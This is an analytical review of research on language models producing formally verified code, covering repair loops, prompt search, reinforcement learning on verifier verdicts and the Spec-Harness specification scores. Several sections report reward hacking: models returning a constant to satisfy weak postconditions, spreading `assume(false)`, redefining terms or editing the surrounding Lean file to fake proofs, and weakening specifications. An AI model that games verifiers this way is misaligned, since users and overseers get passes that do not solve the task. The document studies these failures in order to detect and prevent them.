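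The previous best result, 86.2%, came from *DafnyPro* (2026), which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In addition to verifier feedback, DafnyPro prunes invariants and supplies proof hints from a hand-compiled library. The hints alone added about ten percentage points. AxDafny has no such library, so the closer comparison is with DafnyPro without hints, which it beats by 16 points. But the two systems used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loop's design from that of the model's ability.

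Restoring annotations is easier than writing a program, so Breen and colleagues also built LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 competition problems with Dafny specifications. The model must write both the program and its proof. The table shows how many tasks GPT-5.5 solved in one attempt, how many AxDafny solved, and how many of AxDafny's verified programs then passed the competition's original tests.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified, one attempt | Verified, AxDafny | Verified and passed the original tests |
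|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | Not reported |

Overall, the pass rate rose from 11.6% to 56.4%. The gains continued over more iterations than on DafnyBench, which makes sense because a failed attempt may need a different algorithm as well as better annotations. But the experiment had no control group that got the same number of attempts without feedback. The 45-point increase therefore combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of trying up to 20 times, and only the VERINA experiment separates the two.

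AxDafny freezes the specification, and Breen and colleagues enforce this with several checks. A script confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file. A filter rejects commands that let Dafny assume a claim or skip a proof. Dafny then verifies the file, and a language model looks for cheating that the scripts would miss.

That last check matters because a model can make a clause trivially true without changing its wording. If the postcondition is `ensures Sorted(a)`, for example, the model can redefine `Sorted` as a property that every list has. The script, at least as the paper describes it, has a second gap. A model could weaken the specification by adding a precondition to the main method while leaving all the original clauses in place. The benchmark's scoring rules should prevent this, because they forbid any modification of the supplied specification.

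As an independent check, Breen and colleagues compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the original tests under the competition's limits. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium tasks, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None returned a wrong answer. This is encouraging evidence about the specifications, but the programs that ran out of time or memory might have given wrong answers on the tests they didn't finish.

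Even so, 70% of the verified programs would have failed in the competition. The specifications define which answers are right but generally do not limit running time or memory, so a slow exhaustive search can satisfy them, and it is often easier to prove correct than a fast algorithm. Some of the slowness comes from the translation to Python, where Dafny's sets and maps run slower than Python's own, so probably fewer than 89 of the algorithms are inefficient.

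### Loops in which the model writes the specification

Freezing the specification prevents a model from changing it to get rid of an error. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *VerifyThisBench*. They took 154 tasks from an annual verification contest and asked models to write the specification, code and proof from a plain-language description, in each of seven verification tools. Each model had one attempt, then four revisions with error messages. The pass rate of the best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, rose from 3.62% on the first attempt to 9.37% after the revisions.

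These scores are also out of date, but Deng and colleagues asked each model whether the specification in its accepted output matched the task, a check that most other experiments lack. For seven of the nine models, the share of accepted outputs that the model judged to match was lower after the revisions than after the first attempt.

Running 154 tasks in each of seven tools gives 1,078 cases, so the percentages convert to these counts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 25 cases on the first attempt and judged 22 of those passes to match the task. After the revisions, it passed 86 and judged 39 to match. Its passes more than tripled, but the number it judged to match less than doubled. DeepSeek's model went from 11 passes to 56, and from 10 matches to 26.

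A model's opinion of its own work is weak evidence, but Deng and colleagues checked some of the accepted outputs by hand and found most models' judgements honest, except o3-mini's. If the judgements are roughly right, the loop produced more correct results but many more empty or mistaken ones. The error messages may have led models to drop demanding clauses, or the later passes may have come from harder tasks, on which a model is more likely to misstate the intent. The published figures do not distinguish between these two explanations.

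Other experiments found a smaller gap. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that produced solutions to HumanEval's Python tasks by way of Dafny. It converged on a solution for 144 of the 164 tasks, and 127 of those solutions passed all the tests. The other 17 (12%) failed at least one.

In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 178 Dafny tasks described in ordinary language. After verification, they tried to prove automatically that each program and its specification were equivalent to a reference. With one attempt, 62.4% of the outputs verified and 56.2% were also proved equivalent. With up to five rounds of plain repair, 73.6% verified and 65.2% were also proved equivalent. Repair added 11.2 points to the pass rate and 9.0 points to the equivalence rate, so most of the extra passes matched the reference.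 The true share may be higher, because a failed equivalence proof does not show that two programs differ.

Liu and colleagues built a system that sorts each error into a category and applies a matching repair. It verified 91.6% of the tasks, and 86.5% were equivalent. One of its rules shows how a repair loop can alter a specification without any intent to cheat. When Dafny reports that a postcondition might not hold, the system can treat this as a gap in the specification and add a precondition. This is right if the description calls for a non-negative integer and the specification omits that condition. But a precondition that only excludes the inputs on which the program fails would also remove the error.

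The paper claims that a verifier eliminates overfitting, but its own results contradict this by showing a five-point gap between verified and equivalent programs. Many entries in its reference list also concern unrelated subjects, such as 3D advertising and 5G networks, so its numbers deserve less weight than those of AxDafny or VERINA.

### How GEPA searches for prompts

A basic repair loop carries nothing over from one task to the next, so if a model makes the same syntax error on a hundred tasks, the loop has to correct it a hundred times. Prompt search is meant to avoid this repetition by putting guidance against such errors in a prompt used for every task.

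The main experiment with a formal verifier uses a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, short for "Genetic-Pareto". They argue that reinforcement learning wastes information because it reduces each attempt to a number, even when the scoring process has produced a detailed error message. GEPA gives that message to a language model, which can draw conclusions from it.

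The method splits the training tasks into a feedback set and a comparison set and starts with a single prompt, called the seed. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
2. The target model, whose performance the search is trying to improve, uses this prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks. GEPA records its reasoning, its outputs, the scores and the error messages.
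3. A reflection model reads the record, diagnoses in words what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. The target model tries the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score does not improve, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If it does improve, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every task in the comparison set.

When the budget of runs is exhausted, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

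The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it picks a prompt in the first step. Suppose there are five comparison tasks. Prompt A solves the first two, prompt B solves the other three, and prompt C solves only the third and fourth. A search that always extended the best prompt would build on B alone and might never use what made A succeed. GEPA instead finds the best prompts for each task. It drops C, because B does at least as well on every task and better on one. No other prompt beats A or B in this way, so these two form the Pareto front. GEPA picks between them at random in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best, so it chooses A with probability 2/5 and B with 3/5.

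Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition mathematics, question answering and fact checking. It beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. None of the six tasks used a formal verifier, although the paper recommends compiler errors as one kind of feedback.

### Prompt search for Java specifications

*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, April 2026) applied GEPA to writing specifications for existing Java methods, the task that the `changeCase` example comes from. The October revision, *Spec-Harness*, corrects some of the results.

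OpenJML's verdict is binary, which gives a search little to work with when most attempts fail. Misu and colleagues therefore used a graded score.

| Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified | 1.0 |
| One verification error, no syntax errors | 0.3 |
| Two or more verification errors, no syntax errors | 0.1 |
| Any syntax error, or no output | 0.0 |

The reflection model also received a description of each error, so it could distinguish a specification that OpenJML could not read from one that failed on a single clause.

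The average score can rise more from changes that produce no new passes than from changes that do. A prompt that turns ten syntax errors into ten specifications with one verification error each gains 3.0 points, while one that turns four such near misses into passes gains only 2.8. The score also rewards deleting a failing clause as much as correcting it, since either change can raise the score from 0.3 to 1.0. A specification with many ambitious clauses has more chances to produce a second error than one with a single modest clause. Nothing in the score offsets this, and many of the specifications that OpenJML accepted in the study required almost nothing.

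Misu and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the target model and the reflection model, and ran the search at the software's "medium" budget setting. They started from three hand-written prompts that had done badly, moderately and well in an earlier comparison. The zero-shot prompt contained instructions but no examples. The other two contained worked examples. One used a least-to-most approach, which solves simpler subproblems first, and the other used chain-of-thought reasoning, which spells out the intermediate steps.

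The tasks came from FormalBench, a collection of Java methods. The October revision used 101 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 511 for the final test. (The April version gives the split as 100, 50 and 512.) A second test used 118 tasks from another collection, SpecGenBench. The search used nothing from SpecGenBench except two other tasks, which served as the worked examples.

On SpecGenBench, the search raised the zero-shot prompt's pass rate from 39.8% to 46.6%. On FormalBench, the rate was 17.8% before the search and 18.6% after it. According to the October revision, one of the other two prompts got worse on SpecGenBench and one stayed the same. No optimised prompt beat the best hand-written one.

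The April version was more favourable to optimisation. It reported that on SpecGenBench the chain-of-thought prompt rose from 44.1% to 46.6% and the least-to-most prompt from 45.66% to 45.70%. The second increase should have raised suspicion, because with 118 tasks each additional success adds 0.85 points, so a single run of each prompt can't produce a difference of 0.04 points.

### What the experiment shows about a ceiling

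Misu and colleagues interpreted their April results as a performance ceiling, meaning that optimisation helps a weak prompt but adds little to a good one. The pattern fits that reading, since the zero-shot prompt had the most to gain. The search may have done little more than add what the better prompts already contained.

The pattern rests on small improvements, though, of eight tasks out of 118 on SpecGenBench and four out of 511 on FormalBench. The gain of eight could be luck, depending on how many tasks changed in each direction, which the percentages don't show. If the new prompt gained eight tasks and lost none, chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 12, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 20% of the time.

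The larger gain came on SpecGenBench, which is also odd, since the search had trained on tasks from FormalBench. SpecGenBench may have easier methods, so more of its specifications were close to passing, or the difference may be noise. Repeating the whole search several times from the same seed would help decide between these explanations.

Even if the differences are real, a search with a single budget can't establish a ceiling. That would require increasing the budget and finding that the pass rate no longer improved. The reflection model may also have limited the search. GPT-4o had to diagnose its own mistakes, and if it couldn't identify why OpenJML rejected a loop invariant, it was unlikely to write a prompt that explained the problem. A stronger reflection model might have found more to improve. Misu and colleagues acknowledge that using one model in both roles is a limitation.

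The paper's own data suggest that 46.6% is at most a limit for GPT-4o with this kind of prompt. In the April version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66.7% on SpecGenBench with a hand-written four-example prompt, in a procedure that also returns verifier feedback to the model. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, reached 86.7% by starting with a large set of candidate clauses and deleting those that the verifier refuted. A higher pass rate is not necessarily better, however, because the clauses that remain may be trivial.

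Few other studies have run a prompt search scored by a formal verifier. The closest in method is *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026), which applies rounds of GEPA to a system that writes Lean proofs. A language model judges whether each draft is ready for Lean or needs another rewrite, and it is told that running Lean is not its job. The search therefore relies on the model's judgment instead of a verifier's result.

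Proof2Silicon, a 2025 system by Jha, Wan and Chen, uses reinforcement learning to repair prompts for verified code and hardware. Liu and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for SkillForge, where it verified 85.4% of the Dafny tasks, compared with 73.6% for plain repair. Their adaptation generates five candidates per task and uses the verifier to select among them. As they describe it, this is closer to resampling than to searching for one prompt that works on new tasks.

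*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checking, shows how to state a prompt-search result narrowly. It used GEPA to improve the citation-checking prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The new prompt did better on test data the optimiser had never seen, but Haiku still did not match frontier models running the default prompt. The paper limits its conclusion to the one model it optimised. It also warns that prompt optimisers leak by default, because the reflection model sees individual failures and can write details of the dataset into the prompt. Misu and colleagues guarded against this by testing on separate tasks. Their result supports the similarly narrow conclusion that, at one budget, GPT-4o did not find a prompt for itself that got more specifications past OpenJML than the best handwritten prompt.

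## Experiments that train models on pass-or-fail verdicts

Training on a verifier's verdicts changes the model itself, unlike repair loops and prompt search, so any improvement carries over to new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, the older training method, needs worked solutions for the model to imitate, and verified programs are scarce. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a score for each output, and a verifier can provide the score automatically.

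### How a verdict becomes an update

GRPO, the method that Rad and colleagues modelled, compares each output with the others in its group. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an output's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the output's probability. With a group of eight, the possible results include these:

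| Passes in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight outputs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Failed outputs get the same reward even if one was a single invariant short of a proof and another was gibberish.

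If each output passes independently with probability q, a group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8

When a model's attempts at a task are scored relative to each other, it learns from the task only if some attempts pass and others fail. For eight independent attempts that each pass with probability q, the chance of this is 99% for q = 0.5 and 57% for q = 0.1, but under 8% for q = 0.01. The model therefore learns mostly from tasks that it sometimes passes. A lone pass gets a large advantage whether it is a real solution or a trick.

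### Tan's first run

Max Tan's 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, applied this method to Dafny. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tan, had used language models to turn these problems into Dafny specifications. Each task consisted of a description in ordinary language, a specification and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

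Tan trained on 618 tasks and held out 265, for a total of 883. Bursuc and colleagues had the same number of APPS tasks before their compilation, formatting and quality checks cut the set to 677. Tan's 883 tasks therefore appear to include about 200 that those checks rejected.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards groups in which every output got the same reward. DAPO also lets one update raise the probability of a piece of text by more than it can lower it, so rare successes count for more. The model worked on 16 tasks at a time and wrote eight outputs for each, and the run called Dafny about 200,000 times.

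A verified program earned a reward of 1, a program that compiled but didn't verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. An output also earned 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause in the specification it was given, or if it told Dafny to skip a proof.

On the held-out tasks, with one attempt each, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. Tan gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they are not quite pass rates because of the credit for compiling. Even if every program that failed verification had compiled, the pass rate v would satisfy

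v + 0.1 × (1 − v) = 0.581

which gives v = 53.4%. The true pass rate at that checkpoint was therefore between 53.4% and 58.1%. By the end of the run, the average reward had reached 0.752 on the training tasks but had slipped to 0.539 on the held-out ones, which suggests some overfitting.

### Programs that pass without solving the task

To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the model's outputs for five held-out tasks, logged at every checkpoint. The verified programs were often very short, and the outputs soon changed little between checkpoints, as if the model had settled on a few templates.

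One of the five tasks was called Cowbell Packing. Slightly simplified and with clearer names, the accepted program looks like this:

```
method SmallestBox(sizes: seq<int>, boxes: int)
    returns (answer: int)
  requires ValidInput(sizes, boxes)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;
}
```

The title and inputs match a known competition problem. The task is to find the smallest box size that holds all the cowbells, given their sizes and the number of boxes, with at most two cowbells per box. For cowbells of sizes 2 and 5 and a single box, the answer is 7. This program returns 0. Dafny puts 0 in place of `answer` in the postcondition, gets `0 >= 0`, and accepts the program for every valid input.

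An adequate postcondition would require that the cowbells fit into boxes of the returned size and do not fit into smaller ones. Proving that a program satisfies it would take an argument about which cowbells to pair. The specification that Tan's model received included neither requirement, so the proof did not need that argument.

GRPO would reinforce the shortcut. Suppose that seven of the eight outputs try to pack the cowbells and fail because Dafny can't prove that an index stays in range, while the eighth returns the constant 0 and passes. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. These advantages would be the same if all seven failures compiled and earned 0.1, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The update then makes the model less likely to attempt the packing algorithm and more likely to return the constant.

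Tan calls this specification hacking and describes a second pattern, specification leakage. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification defined a helper function that computed a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program just called the helper. Unlike the cowbell program, this one returns what the specification's author wanted, but the pass is weak evidence of programming ability and the model learns little from it. Marking the helper as `ghost`, Dafny's label for code that exists only for specifications, would have blocked the direct call, although the model could still have copied the formula.

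The third pattern was a drift towards programs that compiled without verifying, which the 0.1 reward encouraged.

Tan does not report how common any of these patterns were, and five tasks out of 265 are too few for an estimate. The thesis defines a stricter success criterion, under which a program must verify, leave the specification intact and use no forbidden constructs. But `answer := 0;` meets all three conditions, so the stricter count would also include it. The share of the 58.1% that came from solved tasks is therefore unknown. APPS problems come with test cases, so Tan could have estimated this share by compiling the accepted programs and running the tests, as Breen and colleagues did for AxDafny.

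### Filtered tasks and multi-turn training

To remedy this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the benchmark's own checks. Each task was scored from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution the specification leaked. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that were reasonably faithful and not trivially easy, even if they leaked a little of the solution.

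The filter kept 29% of the APPS tasks and 58% of the tasks from other sources. The thesis has no better measure of how many APPS tasks were faulty, but this one is rough because the filter also removed easy tasks and relied on one model's judgement.

Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. With the small model, the average held-out reward started at 0.003. Since the smallest positive reward was 0.1, at most 3% of outputs earned any reward. If the training tasks were similar, all eight outputs earned zero in at least three-quarters of the groups at first, so those groups provided no training signal. The held-out reward climbed to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 within another 30 steps. The reward on the training tasks roughly halved over the same period, so overfitting doesn't explain the fall. Tan does not identify another cause.

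For the final experiment, Tan switched to a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and let it revise its work. After a failure, the model received the task again with its latest attempt and Dafny's error messages, for up to four attempts in all. A pass on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt cut the reward by a quarter.

| | First run | Filtered tasks | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
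| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
| Held-out tasks | 265 from APPS | 230 from eight sources | The filtered set |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | Up to 4 |
| Measure | Average reward | Average reward | Share of attempted tasks verified |
| Before training | 2.2% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Best checkpoint | 58.1% | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| Final checkpoint | 53.9% | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The abstract of Tan's thesis describes multi-turn training as raising the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. These figures are the final results of two separate runs with different models, and the multi-turn run began at 5.4%. The gap between the runs is 21 points at their final checkpoints but only eight when comparing each run's best checkpoint. Tan acknowledges that the runs differ in too many ways to show what multi-turn feedback contributed.

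The gap between 58.1% and 31.1% is even harder to interpret. The two figures come from different tasks, models and numbers of attempts, and one is an average reward at the best checkpoint while the other is a pass rate at the last. The 27-point difference does not measure the share of hacked passes in the first run, because the filter removed easy tasks along with faulty ones. Even a model that never exploited a specification would have scored lower on the remaining tasks.

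The extra attempts seem to have helped very little. In a log of 320 held-out episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. In more than half of the training episodes that began with a failure, the model's edits later shrank to nothing or almost nothing. The model mostly got better at first attempts, and partly at basic formatting. The share of its replies that weren't in the required format fell from about 70% at the start to 1–2% by the end. In AxDafny, by contrast, much stronger models gained a great deal from error messages.

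Tan did not measure specification hacking on the filtered tasks, so it's unclear how much the filter prevented. Ma and colleagues also train with frozen specifications, but they audit those specifications so that a pass should mean the task was solved.

### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

A simpler way to learn from a verifier is to sample many outputs, fine-tune the model on the ones the verifier accepts, and repeat with the fine-tuned model. A false pass is dangerous here because it becomes a training example for the next round's model.

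*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, a loop of this kind for Verus. Fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub had Verus proofs at the time, far too few for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers collected 45,395 Rust functions, and GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 of them in the subset of Rust that Verus supports. GPT-4o also wrote the first specifications and, in a month of continuous use, the first thousand or so proofs. Open models then took over, and after three rounds SAFE had 9,706 verified functions.

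The researchers tested the trained model on 139 programs with specifications written by people, where it had to supply only the proof annotations. The success rate of DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, rose from 9.4% to 43.2% with one attempt per program. Because the code and the specification were both fixed, the model could not pass by using a trick like returning 0.

SAFE also trains the model on its failures. When the model finds a proof, the loop pairs each earlier failed version and its error message with the successful one. Repair worked much better than in Tan's run. The model solved 59.7% of the benchmark with a hundred independent attempts per program, and 70.5% with ten attempts and ten repairs of each.

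Language models wrote the training specifications, and some were trivial, so Chen and colleagues filtered them. They kept a specification if it accepted at least 80% of known input-output pairs and rejected at least 60% of pairs in which they had randomly changed the output. They set the second threshold low because complete specifications would have been too hard for the early models to prove, and because the aim was to produce useful proofs for training, not to certify the code. The filter mainly had to remove specifications that Verus can prove without any annotations, since a model can't learn to write annotations from proofs that have none. An example is a specification that requires only that a binary search return a non-negative position.

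Chen and colleagues repeated the last round with proofs for randomly chosen specifications, many of which would have failed the filter. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 30.2%. The model had scored 42.4% before that round, so training on the unfiltered proofs was worse than skipping the round. But 16 of the 18 programs it no longer solved came from the benchmark's 38 verification-contest tasks, and accuracy on the largest part of the benchmark did not change. The size of the effect may therefore depend heavily on the kind of task. A third model, trained only on the unfiltered proofs, reached 17.3%, although it also had less training data.

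In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Rust with Verus specifications and proofs. Because the model also wrote the new specification, it could pass by making it weaker than the original. The model's weights stayed fixed, and accepted outputs were added to later prompts as examples. This is not strictly training, but false passes can spread in the same way.

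Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 programs with the filters off. At first, only one translation used `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept anything after it. That translation became an example, and the model soon used the statement in all its programs. Banning the statement led to other tricks, including trivial specifications and a rarely used option that permits infinite loops.

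The full system has three filters. One searches the text for known bypasses. Another uses a language model to check whether the translation matches the Dafny original. The third uses an "exploit model" to look for a trivial program that satisfies each new specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the trivial program, AlphaVerus discards the translation. The run ended with 247 accepted translations and 579 successful exploits, so trivial solutions were evidently easy to find, although one specification can account for several exploits.

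An exploit model would very likely have caught the cowbell specification, because a constant satisfies it. It would be less reliable when the only wrong programs that satisfy a specification are more elaborate, and failing to find an exploit does not prove that a specification is adequate.

### Provers trained on Lean's verdict

Tan's specifications were also frozen, so freezing a weak specification is not enough. Theorem provers for mathematics have an advantage because any valid proof of the intended statement is a solution.

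AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, was the first prominent success of this approach. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. For hard problems, it also trained on variants of the problem. In 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A bad translation probably does less harm here than a weak postcondition does in Dafny, because the model still gets practice from proving the wrong theorem, unless the error has made the theorem trivial.

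DeepSeek-Prover, also from 2024, learned from Lean's verdicts on its own proofs. Its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 7.1% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam university competition, with 1,024 attempts per problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a later system that works with Lean one lemma at a time and solved 87.9% of the same benchmark. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that this system also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that two other systems solved all 12.

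Even when the theorem statement is sound, a model can exploit the way its trainers check the proof. The clearest example comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Meituan on an open model with 560 billion parameters. The reward required that Lean accept the file and that the target theorem match the original. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate jumped. The model could still edit everything around the theorem, such as imports and helper definitions, and the Meituan team found that it had learned to cheat by doing so. AxDafny's script had a similar weakness, because a model could keep a postcondition's wording and redefine a term in it.

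The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They used 1,024 training problems to compare the resulting model with the one that had learned to cheat.

| Checks passed | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem also matches | 97.6% | 68.6% |
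| The rest of the file is also clean | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the original checks, the cheating model scored 29 points higher than the repaired model. Under the stricter check, the cheating model had 286 valid proofs and the repaired model had 499. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that training can raise a pass rate while producing fewer valid results, because the two models share their first 80 training steps and differ mainly in the reward they received afterwards.

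However, 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the original checks still failed the stricter one. The model may have kept some tricks from before step 80, or the stricter check may reject some legitimate proofs. The repaired model also trained against the same check that scored it, so the 499 proofs that passed could include tricks the check misses. Running the proofs through an independent tool such as Comparator would help settle both questions.

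## Ways to measure whether a specification says enough

A stricter file check can stop a model from tampering with a theorem, as it did for LongCat-Flash-Prover, but it can't establish whether an untouched specification describes the task. Tan's model left the cowbell specification intact and still passed by returning 0. Several research groups have therefore built methods for testing the specification itself. Most check that it accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. They differ mainly in where those results come from.

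### How Spec-Harness checks a specification

Spec-Harness, which Misu and colleagues built for Java, scores the precondition and the postcondition separately. It replaces a method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, then uses OpenJML to check whether the specification holds for that pair.

Take `changeCase`, the case-swapping method from the opening section. Its model-written specification admits only characters from "A" to "z" and requires only that a lowercase letter yield some uppercase letter. For the input "a" and the output "A", the stub looks roughly like this:

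```
//@ ensures (c >= 'A' && c <= 'z') ==>
//@   ((c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==>
//@     (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z'));
public char changeCase(char c) {
  //@ assume c == 'a';
  return 'A';
}
```

The `assume` line fixes the input and the `return` line fixes the output, so OpenJML has no loop to check and needs no invariants. The stub guards the postcondition with the original precondition, because otherwise a correct postcondition would score lower on inputs that its precondition excludes.

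A failed proof doesn't show that a specification rejects a pair, because the solver may have stopped without an answer. Spec-Harness therefore attempts two proofs in parallel, one of the guarded postcondition and one of its negation. Proving the first counts as an acceptance, and proving the second counts as a rejection. If OpenJML finds neither proof within 300 seconds, Spec-Harness excludes the pair from the score.

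The scores use three kinds of test data. A valid pair (i, o) comes from running a known-correct version of the method. An altered pair (i, o′) keeps the input but replaces the output with a wrong value, called a mutant. An invalid input makes the method fail, for example by raising an exception. With P(i) for "the precondition admits i" and Q(i, o) for "the postcondition accepts o on input i", the four scores are:

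| Score | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | valid pairs with P(i) ⇒ Q(i, o) / all valid pairs | A wrong postcondition |
| PostComp | altered pairs with P(i) and not Q(i, o′) / all altered pairs | A weak postcondition |
| PreCorr | valid inputs with P(i) / all valid inputs | A precondition that is too strong |
| PreComp | invalid inputs with not P(i) / all invalid inputs | A precondition that is too weak |

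The counts include only the checks that OpenJML could decide. A method with no postcondition would get a perfect PostCorr under these formulas, so Misu and colleagues give such specifications 0 on all four scores, as they do when the model has changed the code.

### The scores for changeCase

The calculation is easy to do by hand for five valid pairs, with two mutants each, one character below the right output and one above. (Spec-Harness itself uses up to five mutants per output.)

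| Valid pair | Input admitted? | Right output | One character lower | One character higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → A | Yes | Accepted | `@` rejected | `B` accepted |
| m → M | Yes | Accepted | `L` accepted | `N` accepted |
| Z → z | Yes | Accepted | `y` accepted | `{` accepted |
| + → + | No | Accepted | `*` accepted | `,` accepted |
| ~ → ~ | No | Accepted | `}` accepted | Delete character accepted |

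The specification accepts all five correct outputs, so PostCorr is 5/5 = 1.0. It rejects only one of the ten mutants, the "@" that falls just outside the uppercase letters, so PostComp is 1/10 = 0.1. The precondition admits three of the five inputs, so PreCorr is 3/5 = 0.6. PreComp is undefined here because no character makes the method fail.

For "+" and "~", the specification accepts every output because its precondition excludes those inputs, which makes the guarded postcondition true whatever the method returns. This links the two halves of the specification, as some variants of it show:

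| Specification | PostCorr | PostComp | PreCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Same postcondition, no precondition | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Exact postcondition, same precondition | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exact postcondition, no precondition | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Postcondition `true`, no precondition | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| "The result equals the input", no precondition | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

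Misu and colleagues argue that a low score shows which clause to repair and whether to strengthen or weaken it. That is mostly right, but someone who saw only the PostComp of 0.6 might try to strengthen a postcondition that is already exact. The PreCorr of 0.6 shows that the fault is in the precondition.

The postcondition "the result equals the input" is false for every letter, yet it rejects all ten mutants and gets a perfect PostComp score. The postcondition `false` would get the same score. A model rewarded only for PostComp could therefore succeed by writing specifications that nothing satisfies, and a model rewarded only for PostCorr could succeed by writing `true`. Misu and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called Post-Harness, which a specification passes only if both measures reach a chosen threshold, usually 0.75.

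### Where the test data come from

The scores are only as informative as the tests used to compute them. FormalBench comes with two or three example input-output pairs per task, so Misu and colleagues generated more. They collected inputs from an automatic test generator, boundary values and a search for inputs that expose deliberate faults. They then ran the reference implementation, the benchmark's own code for the task, on each input to get the expected output. Five pairs per task exercise about 98% of the branches in the reference code and expose about 89% of the deliberate faults.

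Five pairs is a small number. In a sample of 360 specifications, using 12 pairs instead of five changed the share that reached a given threshold by about two percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. The researchers therefore treat differences of up to about six points as too small to interpret.

They also keep two separate lists of pairs, one for feedback to a model and one for final scoring. Without this separation, a model with access to the tests could write a postcondition that lists the five tested inputs with their correct outputs and allows any output for every other input. It would score 1.0 on PostCorr, PostComp and PreCorr, but its PostComp on five new inputs would be 0.

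Weak postconditions can also pass when the mutants are close to the right answer. For an integer, Spec-Harness typically tries the right output plus or minus 1 and 2, and also 0. Suppose a method returns 10 for some inputs and 20 for the others. The postcondition "the result is 10 or 20" rejects all these mutants and gets a perfect PostComp, although it doesn't state which inputs give which result. Misu and colleagues acknowledge that mutants can't expose a postcondition that lists all the possible results when there are only a few.

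Other limitations make scores too low. The stubs can't express methods that update an array in place, and OpenJML's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding. Spec-Harness also doesn't score rules about what a method may change, so for the largest-element task it could not detect that a specification lets the program fill the list with zeros.

### How well Spec-Harness matches human judgement

To validate the scores, Misu and colleagues had two computer science doctoral students, each with seven years of Java experience, rate 100 verified specifications. The students worked separately, without seeing the scores or knowing which model wrote each specification. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 on completeness and 0.75 on whether a specification was adequate overall.

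PreCorr had a kappa of 0.72 against the ratings the students agreed on, and PreComp had a kappa of 0.70. PostComp had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the completeness ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. These results are reasonably good for scores based on five pairs.

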